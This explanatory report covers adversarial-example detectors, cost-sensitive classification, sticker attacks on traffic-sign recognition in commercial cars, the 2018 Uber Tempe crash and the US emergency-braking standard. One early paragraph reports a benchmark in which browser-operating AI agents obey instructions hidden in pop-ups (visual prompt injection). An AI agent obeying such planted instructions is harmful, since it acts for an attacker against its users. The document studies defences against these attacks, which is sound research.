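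Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained their detector on attacks aimed at it. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it still missed between 51% and 57% of adaptive attacks in the main tests, and up to 96% when the attacker measured the size of changes differently. Four older kinds of detector missed 97% to 100%. The training helped, but even in the main tests the detector needs a cost ratio of roughly 110 to 130 at an attack rate of 1 in 1,000. VoteAlign needs 0.3 against attackers who ignore it, but nobody can say how much of that advantage would remain until someone attacks VoteAlign directly. Some researchers now make direct attack the standard test. For example, the final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026) uses only attacks that also try to evade the detector.

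Training on adaptive attacks can also replace missed attacks with false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) covers AI agents that operate a computer or browser and may obey instructions hidden in a pop-up. Retraining a detector on such pop-ups cut the attackers' success rate to zero, from 91.5% for one agent and 87% for another. But the false alarm rate on similar pages with harmless notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%.

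*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. For a specially built classifier, the detector flags every successful attack up to a stated size, however the attacker made it. Its false-alarm rate was 10.5% for the smallest attacks considered and 95% for the largest. On a standard model, false alarms ranged from 9% to 55% and the guarantee covered only some of the attacks, though an adaptive attacker got past the detector at most 2.8% of the time. Even with a 10.5% false-alarm rate, if 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, the detector is worth using only when a missed attack is at least about 105 times as harmful as a false alarm. Such a detector suits an operator for whom a missed attack would do great harm and using the fallback causes little trouble.

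### When the threshold changes the attack rate

So far the attack rate has been treated as fixed, but attackers may try more often when they expect to succeed, and they may also change their attacks. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes how intruders can use more powerful attacks when the threshold is high, and how lowering it forces them to weaken their attacks to stay hidden but causes more false alarms.

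This can change which threshold has the lowest cost. In the earlier example of a million images with 10 attacks, the low threshold had a lower cost than the high one only if R was above about 1,000. Suppose instead that attackers try 100 times against the high threshold, where one attempt in ten succeeds, but give up against the low threshold, where only one in a hundred would. The high threshold then produces 100 false alarms and 10 missed attacks, for a cost of 100 + 10R. The low threshold produces only its 1,000 false alarms, so its cost is lower once R is above 90.

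If a detector deters all attacks, every alarm it raises is false, so it can look useless. If the operator raises the threshold in response, the attacks may return.

One solution is to choose the threshold with the smallest loss when the attacker responds as effectively as possible, which is how *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) defines the optimal fixed threshold. For an image detector, this means using the detection rate against adaptive attacks at each threshold. The table below gives a rough version of this calculation, based on Yun and colleagues' results for their most successful attack at three thresholds. It assumes that 1 image in 1,000 is attacked and that every attack would succeed without a detector.

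| False-alarm rate | Attacks that fail | Cheapest when R is |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | below about 240 |
| 5% | 21% | between about 240 and 840 |
| 25% | 44% | between about 840 and 1,040 |
| 50% | 69% | above about 1,040 |

If these settings are the only options, an operator with a ratio of 2,000 should therefore accept one that flags half of all untampered images. Few services could work that way without a fallback that takes very little time or money.

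The operator can also prepare for the worst attack rate. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, give an example with a poor detector that catches 75% of attacks and flags 50% of harmless events. Both errors cost the same, and the attacker chooses the attack rate p after seeing the operator's policy. An operator who always trusts the detector makes an error with probability 0.5 − 0.25p, and one who ignores it makes an error with probability p. If the operator trusts it four-fifths of the time, at random, the probability is

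0.8(0.5 − 0.25p) + 0.2p = 0.4.

The attacker's choice of p then makes no difference. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) cites earlier work which found that varying the threshold at random may also help by forcing attackers to use less efficient attacks.

An attacker can't usually alter every image, so assuming that p could reach 1 is too cautious. If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, even VoteAlign's miss rate of 1 in 3,066 means that each attacked image does, on average, about 0.33 times the harm of a false alarm, compared with 0.00027 times for an untampered image. Total harm therefore rises with the attack rate, and the operator should set the threshold for the highest plausible rate.

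## Road signs: which confusions matter and which attacks work

VoteAlign's detection rate, like the 2023 weights, treats every missed attack as equally bad. But reading a stop sign as a speed limit can cause a crash, while reading a 30 mph limit as 25 mph adds 24 seconds to the next mile.

### A cost matrix for signs

The matrix below has a row for each real sign and a column for each possible reading. Its costs are invented, with 1 unit as the cost of driving at 30 mph where the limit is 50:

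| Real sign | Read as stop | Read as 30 mph | Read as 50 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 mph | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 mph | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The costs on either side of the diagonal differ greatly. In *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2018) give a similar example, in which reading a yield sign as a stop sign causes no problem but the reverse may cause a severe accident. This slightly understates the risk of a false stop, which costs 5 units here because another driver may hit a car that stops unexpectedly.

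A car can use such a matrix without retraining its vision model. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, describe the standard rule. For each possible reading, the system multiplies the cost of each mistake by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the reading with the lowest total. Suppose the model gives a sign a 91.8% chance of being a 50 mph limit, 8% of being a 30 mph limit and 0.2% of being a stop sign. The expected costs are:

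- read as 50 mph: 0.002 × 1,000 + 0.08 × 20 = 3.6
- read as 30 mph: 0.002 × 1,000 + 0.918 × 1 = 2.9
- read as stop: 0.08 × 5 + 0.918 × 5 = 5.0

The car should therefore drive at 30 mph, even though a 50 mph limit is more than 11 times as likely. If the chance of a stop sign rises to 2% and the chance of a 50 mph limit falls by the same amount, stopping has the lowest expected cost. With only two classes, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost is the same as applying the break-even rule.

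### Why the cheapest reading is often wrong

A car that follows this rule will misread more signs. Hartnett and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using a network that its developers had already hardened against attacks. They chose 100 classes at random to be "sensitive" and set a penalty for each kind of error: 200 for mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one, 5 for the reverse, 2 for confusing two sensitive classes, and 1 for confusing two ordinary ones.

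When the network chose the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely answer, its average cost fell by 63%, from 6.47 to 2.38. Its accuracy also fell, from 68.3% to 61.2%.

Attackers can also choose between causing more errors and causing costlier ones. Against the network that gave the most likely answer, attacks aimed at random wrong answers cut accuracy to 57.0% and raised the average cost to 8.44. Attacks designed to raise the expected cost left accuracy higher, at 60.1%, but raised the average cost to 13.94. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have thought these attacks milder. Giving the lowest-cost answer instead was a good defence, as the same kind of attack then raised the average cost only to 3.50.

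The size of these effects depends on the costs. Hartnett and colleagues chose these mostly arbitrarily, avoiding values that would make the rule trivial. If the cost of 200 were raised without limit, the network would label everything sensitive, like a car that stopped at every sign. The rule also relies on the network's probabilities. When the researchers adjusted these to match how often the network was right, the accuracy of the lowest-cost answers fell to 57.5% and the average cost hardly changed.

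### Training against the costly confusions

An operator can also build the costs into training, so that the model is hardest to fool where fooling it would do the most harm. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) describes a method for this. A pair of classes is costly if its entry in the matrix is above zero, meaning that the operator wants to prevent an attacker from making the model read the first class as the second. During training, the method adds a penalty for each costly misreading that it can't rule out for image changes up to a certain size. For many images, the method can prove that no change up to that size would cause a costly misreading.

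Zhang and Evans tested this on handwritten digits. With a model trained to resist all confusions equally, they could not rule out a 4 being read as a 9 for 10.08% of the 4s. Training against that one confusion reduced the figure to 1.02%, and the error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly. The benefit was smaller when they marked half of the 90 possible pairs as costly (all those starting from an odd digit). The share of images for which they could not rule out a costly confusion then fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%. An operator therefore gains most by marking few confusions as costly. The method worked only on small networks, and Zhang and Evans called the models toys.

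Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, made the idea work on larger networks. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If that answer has a large lead, a small change to the original image can't overturn it. When the answer is correct, the standard guarantee covers every change up to size

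r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the share of copies that give the most common answer, and p₂ is the share that give the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Xin and colleagues replace p₂ with the share that give the most common costly answer. That share is never larger than p₂, so the guarantee covers changes at least as large as before.

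Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 80% of the noisy copies of a stop sign as stop, 15% as yield, and no more than 1% as any one speed limit. The standard guarantee, against any misclassification, covers changes up to size 0.47. If the operator only needs to prevent the sign from being misread as a speed limit, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.79 with the same model.

The researchers also trained networks to widen this margin. In a test on small photographs with one costly pair, they could guarantee that no change up to size 0.5 would cause the costly misreading for 92.4% of images in the vulnerable class. The best method that ignored costs reached 58.0%, with similar overall accuracy. When every misreading of one class was costly, their method reached 54.8% and the method that ignored costs reached 27.3%. But an older method reached 53.5% once they gave that class more weight in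 training, so the new method added little in that case. In a direct comparison on one costly pair, with a smaller limit on the changes, Xin and colleagues' method had a similar guarantee rate to Zhang and Evans's (93.5% against 92.4%) but much better overall accuracy (80.9% against 61.2%).

These guarantees cover only small changes, and neither study tested road signs. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, shifts each colour value by about 0.9% of its range. A sticker on a sign changes fewer pixels but shifts each one much more, and can easily exceed the limit.

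### The stop-sign case study

Luo and colleagues tested their method on road signs, though it offers no guarantee. They used a German collection of 50,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, on which their network was 98.8% accurate. They gave a weight of 0.8 to an attack that makes the network read a stop sign as anything else, and divided the remaining 0.2 equally among all other confusions. They then raised the training penalty for the most heavily weighted confusion in small steps, retraining the network each time. Once accuracy on untampered signs had fallen by more than 1 percentage point, they undid the last increase and moved on to the next confusion.

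The table shows the share of altered stop signs that the network still read correctly. The first attack is a multi-step version of FGSM.

| Attack | Best of three standard defences | Weighted, trained on PGD only | Weighted, trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 61.2% | 80.7% | 87.8% |
| PGD | 63.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.3% | 76.8% | 82.6% |

The weighting clearly helped, although the last column is flattering because the researchers trained the network on the same attacks they tested it with.

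The limit of 1 point on lost accuracy would also allow a fall from 98.8% to 97.8%, which would nearly double the ordinary mistakes, from 1.2% to 2.2% of signs. Suppose the undefended network misreads every altered sign, the defended one reads 86% of them correctly, and 1 in 100,000 sign images is altered. By the condition for hardening a model, the defence then reduces total harm only if a successful attack is more than about 1,160 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. Missing a stop sign could be that much worse than reading a speed limit slightly low. But the defence would be harder to justify if some of the new ordinary mistakes were also misread stop signs, and Luo and colleagues don't say which signs their network got wrong.

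### Tests on four commercial cars

All of these experiments used researchers' own models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on commercially sold cars. They tested four of the following five cars, but didn't say which four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of the four recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

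Wang and colleagues chose three published methods that put stickers on a sign to stop a model from detecting it. All three had already worked on models other than the ones used to develop them. The researchers prepared each attack on two academic models, because manufacturers keep their own systems secret. Three methods, two models and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times by driving the car towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

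All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Only 2 of the 30 combinations fooled a car, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against unfamiliar academic models. The method with the best reported rate, 89.8%, never worked on the cars, though its inventors had once used it to fool a commercial car of an unnamed model.

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. In the original papers, these two methods had worked less than half the time on unfamiliar models, so this car was easier to fool than the academic models. Wang and colleagues don't know why, but suggest one possibility is that the manufacturer tried to reduce false alarms, which would also make signs easier to hide.

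The low success rate is encouraging, but the tests had limits. An attack that fails in all three trials could still work up to 63% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. The cars also moved at only 5 mph, which gave them about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by all five brands. Finally, they did not test attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another, such as a stop sign for a speed limit.

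### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues think the attacks often failed partly because cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears from view. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored after 60 seconds and dropped it only once they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds.

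A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once on the way to it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every look, but one who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the car gets m separate looks and the attack works on each with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ,

chance of a false sign appearing = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

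With five looks and an attack that works half the time, the attacker has a 3.1% chance of hiding a sign and a 96.9% chance of making a false one appear. This gap of 93.8 percentage points is the largest possible for five looks. If the attack works 95% of the time, the gap falls to about 23 points. With two looks, the largest possible gap is 50 points.

The formulas assume that the looks are independent, but a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance of fooling it at 15, which narrows the gap. There would be no gap if the sticker always fooled the camera on either every look or none.

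The researchers also applied a version of these formulas to attacks that they printed out and photographed outdoors. Both attacks in the table come from the same earlier study, and the rates are for academic models:

| Attacker's knowledge | Goal | Average success per video frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the model | Hide a stop sign | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Knows the model | Show a false stop sign | 29.1% | 87.6% |
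| Doesn't know the model | Hide a stop sign | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Doesn't know the model | Show a false stop sign | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Once Wang and colleagues account for the system's memory, showing a false sign is about twice as likely to succeed as hiding a real one if the attacker knows the model, and about five times as likely if the attacker doesn't. Hiding the sign looks easier when each frame is judged separately.

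Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the commercial cars, though. The car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks, and the only car that was fooled had this memory. The researchers only tried to hide signs from the commercial cars, so these tests don't show how often a false sign would have worked.

### Likelihood as well as cost

The expected harm from a confusion is the harm it does each time multiplied by how often it happens, so the worst confusion may not deserve the largest weight. An attacker who doesn't know the model is about five times as likely to succeed at producing a false stop sign as at hiding a real one. If such an attacker tries both equally often, hiding a stop sign deserves the larger weight only if it does more than five times as much harm. It probably does at a busy junction, but perhaps not on a fast road, where a car that stops for a false sign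 may cause a crash.

Ordinary mistakes seem to be far more common than attacks. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the MG ZS displayed the wrong speed limit one time in four in a study by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation. If 1 in 100,000 stop signs were altered and 6.67% of those attacks worked, a car passing a million stop signs would miss about 0.67 of them because of attacks. If it also passed a million speed limits and got a quarter of them wrong, it would make 250,000 mistakes. A missed stop sign would have to be about 375,000 times as harmful as the average wrong speed limit for the two problems to do equal harm. One car's error rate may not be typical, but the attack rate would have to be much higher to change the conclusion that ordinary misreadings deserve serious attention.

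The harm from a misread speed limit depends on what the car does with it. A driver can ignore a wrong number on the dashboard, but a car that controls its own speed may act on it. In July 2026, *Tesla Cybertruck Owner Reports That His Truck Incorrectly Read the 25 MPH* (Aregay, 2026) described an owner's report that his truck read a 25 mph limit as 55 and accelerated rapidly in a residential area. This is a single anecdote, but a road-safety group also found that Tesla's system frequently exceeded speed limits (Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026). *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reported similar results in November, possibly from the same study. None of these reports attributes the errors to an attack.

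An operator should keep the cost of 1,000 in the matrix even if the error is rare, because the rule for choosing a reading already multiplies each cost by its probability. Lowering the cost would count the rarity twice. Training weights such as Luo and colleagues' 0.8, however, should reflect how often each attack is likely to happen and succeed on real roads, because they apply to simulated attacks and the designer decides how many of those to include.

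### What maps and other sensors change

A map that lists stop signs gives the car a second source that stickers can't alter. Its value depends on what the car does when the map and the camera disagree. Suppose the map omits 2% of stop signs and the camera misses 12.4% of the signs an attacker alters. If the car stops whenever either source shows a stop sign, it will miss only about 0.25% of the altered signs, assuming the two failures are independent. But it will also stop for any false sign the camera detects. If the car stops only when both sources agree, it will ignore a false sign unless the map wrongly lists one there, but it will miss about 14% of the altered signs.

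Like memory, stopping when either source shows a sign makes signs harder to hide but does nothing to prevent false ones. This suits a junction where missing a sign is much worse than stopping needlessly. For speed limits, the equivalent is to obey the lower of the two limits, which usually adds seconds to the journey when the lower one is wrong.

Maps had no effect on the tests of commercial cars, because no map would show signs that researchers had put up on a roof. Maps may also lack temporary limits at roadworks. Wang and colleagues also checked the websites and manuals of the 13 brands they knew to offer sign recognition. For 12 of them, including all those they tested, they found no mention of any source other than the camera, though the manufacturers may use maps without saying so.

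Radar may detect a vehicle crossing the junction in time for the car to brake, so it can reduce the harm from a missed stop sign. It doesn't reduce the chance of missing one, because it can't read signs.

Maps and radar also help when there is no attack. Menon (2026) points out in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that recognition may fail when something covers the sign or the sensor. A stop sign hidden by a branch is as dangerous as one hidden by an attacker, and a map can reveal both. A manufacturer can therefore justify the cost of a map without knowing the attack rate, if ordinary obstructions hide enough signs.

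## Emergency braking: the 2018 Tempe crash and the US braking standard

A car that misreads a speed limit often has time to correct the mistake, but a car with somebody in front of it has only a second or two. If it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, it may kill them, and if it brakes hard for nothing, the car behind may hit it and injure people. The errors in this section are all ordinary mistakes that happen without anyone tampering with the car's surroundings, such as by putting stickers on a sign.

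### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel as a safety driver. The table gives the main entries from the car's records, taken from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

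| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
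| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman in time, but the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it couldn't recognize that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that bicycles and vehicles would follow their lanes. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them and its cars had driven the route about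 50,000 times.

In the Tempe crash, mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle was a serious error because each new label erased the evidence of where she was going. The same mistake might look harmless in a cost matrix, since a car should avoid both.

### The one-second delay

Uber let the software brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision needed more than these limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the safety driver had a chance to take over.

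Uber told investigators it did this because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may make technical sense in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected. In terms of the break-even rule, a second of extra data gives a better estimate of the probability that the hazard is real.

But waiting also reduces the benefit of braking. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software detected the emergency, and it covered most of that distance during the delay.

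After the delay, the car would brake if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe, even though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact. In Tempe it was too late to avoid the crash within those limits, so the car never braked hard.

The delay alone probably doesn't explain the death. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber limited how quickly the braking could increase. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 20 to 25 mph. The software would probably have had to predict her path earlier to avoid her altogether.

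The system also gave the safety driver no alert when the delay began, which is harder to defend than the delay itself. A needless beep does far less harm than needless hard braking, so a beep is justified at a much lower probability of a real hazard. Too many beeps might have taught safety drivers to ignore them, as Axelsson expected of staff who monitor computer networks, but Uber was relying on the safety driver in these emergencies.

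### Why the safety driver was a weak fallback

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would still have come too late for the safety driver to stop the car, which needed 2.1 seconds of full braking from 44 mph. She could serve as a fallback only if she was already watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

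The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up only about one second before the impact. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

Uber had reason to doubt this fallback. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Yet supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars, and about five months before the crash Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Research on automation shows that people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails, so a safety driver may become less attentive as the software improves.

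If safety drivers look away a third of the time, and emergencies are no less likely at those moments, then in about a third of emergencies the driver is not ready to brake when the system doesn't. An operator who assumes the driver is always watching will set the cost of suppressing the brakes far too low.

Uber had also switched off a second safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a test track, where the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially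 before hitting it.

### What Uber changed

Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber shortened the one-second delay in stages to see whether false alarms increased, then removed it. The car would now also brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and its braking could build up four times as fast. Volvo's system stayed on. The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

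Uber also put two people in each car again. A camera monitored the one in the driver's seat, and if that person looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor.

Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the delay. This is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because the company was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. At the higher speed, false alarms could be more common and do more harm.

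### What the US standard requires

Uber could choose these settings freely because the United States had no standard for emergency braking at the time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued one in May 2024, after Congress ordered it to. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) introduced Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) for new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded.

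The standard limits both kinds of error. To limit misses, it requires the car to warn its driver and then brake without touching the vehicle or dummy ahead. The table gives the test speeds from the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the regulation.

| Hazard ahead | Car's speed if the driver doesn't brake | Car's speed if the driver brakes too gently |
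|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–80 km/h (6–50 mph) | 70–100 km/h (43–62 mph) |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Vehicle 12–40 metres ahead that starts braking | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph) | |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | |

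All the pedestrian tests except the one with the child include runs in the dark. Outside the tests, the system must also respond to vehicles when the car is travelling at up to 90 mph and to pedestrians at up to 45 mph, though it doesn't have to prevent every collision at those speeds. A car like the one in Tempe, travelling at 44 mph, would therefore have to warn the driver and brake, but the standard doesn't test whether a car can avoid a crossing adult at a speed that high.

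The standard includes two tests to limit false alarms, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. Some sensors used to mistake these plates for obstacles. In the other, the car drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart, one on either side of its lane. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver.

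Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wanted a limit of zero. It argued that passengers would notice braking of 0.25 g and that such braking could distract or confuse the driver. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from the effects of wind or tyre friction, and that braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash.

The standard tests much more strictly for missed braking than for needless braking. A car must avoid collisions over wide ranges of speed, and a single failure counts against it. Carmakers and suppliers had asked for repeated attempts, with many supporting a pass mark of five out of seven, but NHTSA refused because the tests take place in ideal conditions. There are only two false-alarm tests, and a car could pass both and still brake needlessly for shadows or bridges. The standard sets no maximum false-alarm rate, and NHTSA acknowledges that the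 two tests are far from comprehensive. For false alarms the tests don't cover, the agency relies on its power to treat excessive needless braking as a safety defect.

### The price of a life

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. The agency put the cost to carmakers at about $354 million a year, with $282 million for software and $72 million for extra radar on the 5% of vehicles that needed it.

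The agency compared lives with money using the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020 dollars. This value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

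NHTSA estimated that the standard would cost $550,000 to $680,000 per "equivalent" life saved, a measure that counts each injury as a fraction of a death. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at 17 to 21 times that amount, so the standard would be worthwhile even if it cost many times as much as expected. The agency expected a net benefit of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the lifetimes of the vehicles sold in one year.

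The $354 million includes nothing for needless braking. If carmakers sell about 15 million of these vehicles a year, the lower estimate of the net benefit is about $390 per vehicle. The standard would do more harm than good if it led to extra needless braking that cost an average of more than $390 over a vehicle's life. One minor collision could cost several times that, but the average would reach $390 only if such collisions were fairly common.

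### When a false alarm is itself dangerous

Suppose a car brakes needlessly to a stop and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a short reaction time. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they are braking, but the second travels further before its driver reacts. It avoids a collision only if

gap > speed × reaction time.

If the car ahead brakes, a following car with a reaction time of one second needs a gap of at least 11 metres at 25 mph, and 22 metres at 50 mph, to avoid hitting it. With a 12-metre gap, the following car stops just short at 25 mph. At 50 mph, with both cars braking at 7 m/s², it hits the car ahead at a relative speed of about 16 mph. This is one reason Uber's experience at 25 mph is weak evidence about faster roads.

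Gentle braking is much safer. If the first car slows at 0.25 g from 50 mph, a driver 12 metres behind could take two seconds to react and still avoid a collision by braking hard. This calculation supports NHTSA's choice of limit, at least where the driver behind is paying attention. Hard braking is also less dangerous if it lasts only a moment, because half a second at 7 m/s² slows the car by only about 8 mph.

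The cost ratio therefore depends on what is behind the car. Suppose that hard braking for a real pedestrian lowers the chance of death by 50 percentage points, which is worth $5.8 million at the official value. If the road behind is empty, a needless stop might cost $5 in delay and alarm, so the car should brake if the probability of a real pedestrian is above about one in a million. If another car is following so closely that braking has a 50% chance of causing a $100,000 collision, the expected cost of braking is $50,000 and the break-even probability rises to about 0.9%. The dollar figures for the false alarms are invented, but they show how a following car can raise the probability needed to justify braking by a factor of 10,000.

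Even on an empty road, a carmaker shouldn't follow the one-in-a-million figure literally. A car might pass a million objects in a year, and a system that wrongly braked for 0.1% of them would cause 1,000 needless stops. Few people would tolerate such a car, and there would sometimes be traffic behind it. The standard makes this problem more serious because it bars carmakers from fitting an off switch, with a few exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. Drivers tired of needless braking would have to live with it or buy a different car.

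A car with a rear-facing sensor could use a higher threshold for hard braking when another vehicle is close behind. It could also respond in steps, with a warning at a low probability of a crash, light braking at a higher one and full braking only when a crash is likely. A false alarm does more harm at each successive step.

### How often cars brake for nothing

Drivers call needless braking "phantom braking". In February 2022, NHTSA opened investigations into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, and into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints. Six of the Honda complaints alleged collisions with minor injuries. These counts, from when the investigations began, can't give a false-alarm rate, because many drivers never complain and some may complain about braking that was justified.

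Crash records are also hard to interpret. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking could have caused some of these, but so could inattentive drivers following a car that braked normally.

Better data on emergency braking would help. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever emergency braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h when it drafted the standard. The NTSB supported this kind of requirement. Volkswagen objected that investigators would usually need camera footage to judge whether the braking was justified, and that most current vehicles couldn't store it. NHTSA dropped the idea, noting that it could still demand whatever data carmakers already collect.

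### The carmakers' objection

Carmakers argued that requiring complete avoidance would cause needless braking. To stop from a higher speed, a car has to start braking earlier, when a crash is less certain. The driver may still steer away, or the vehicle ahead may speed up again.

Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian raised this concern about the test in which the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. At 80 km/h, a car covers the test's shortest gap, 12 metres, in about half a second. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, called that gap unrealistic, citing research in which the median gap was 1.74 seconds. NHTSA replied that a car following so closely is already near a crash, and that even an attentive driver would struggle to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard. In the agency's tests of six 2023 models at that gap and speed, one passed all five runs and another passed two.

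These results show that a car can stop in time, but not how often it would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. NHTSA answered that carmakers are responsible for preventing needless braking.

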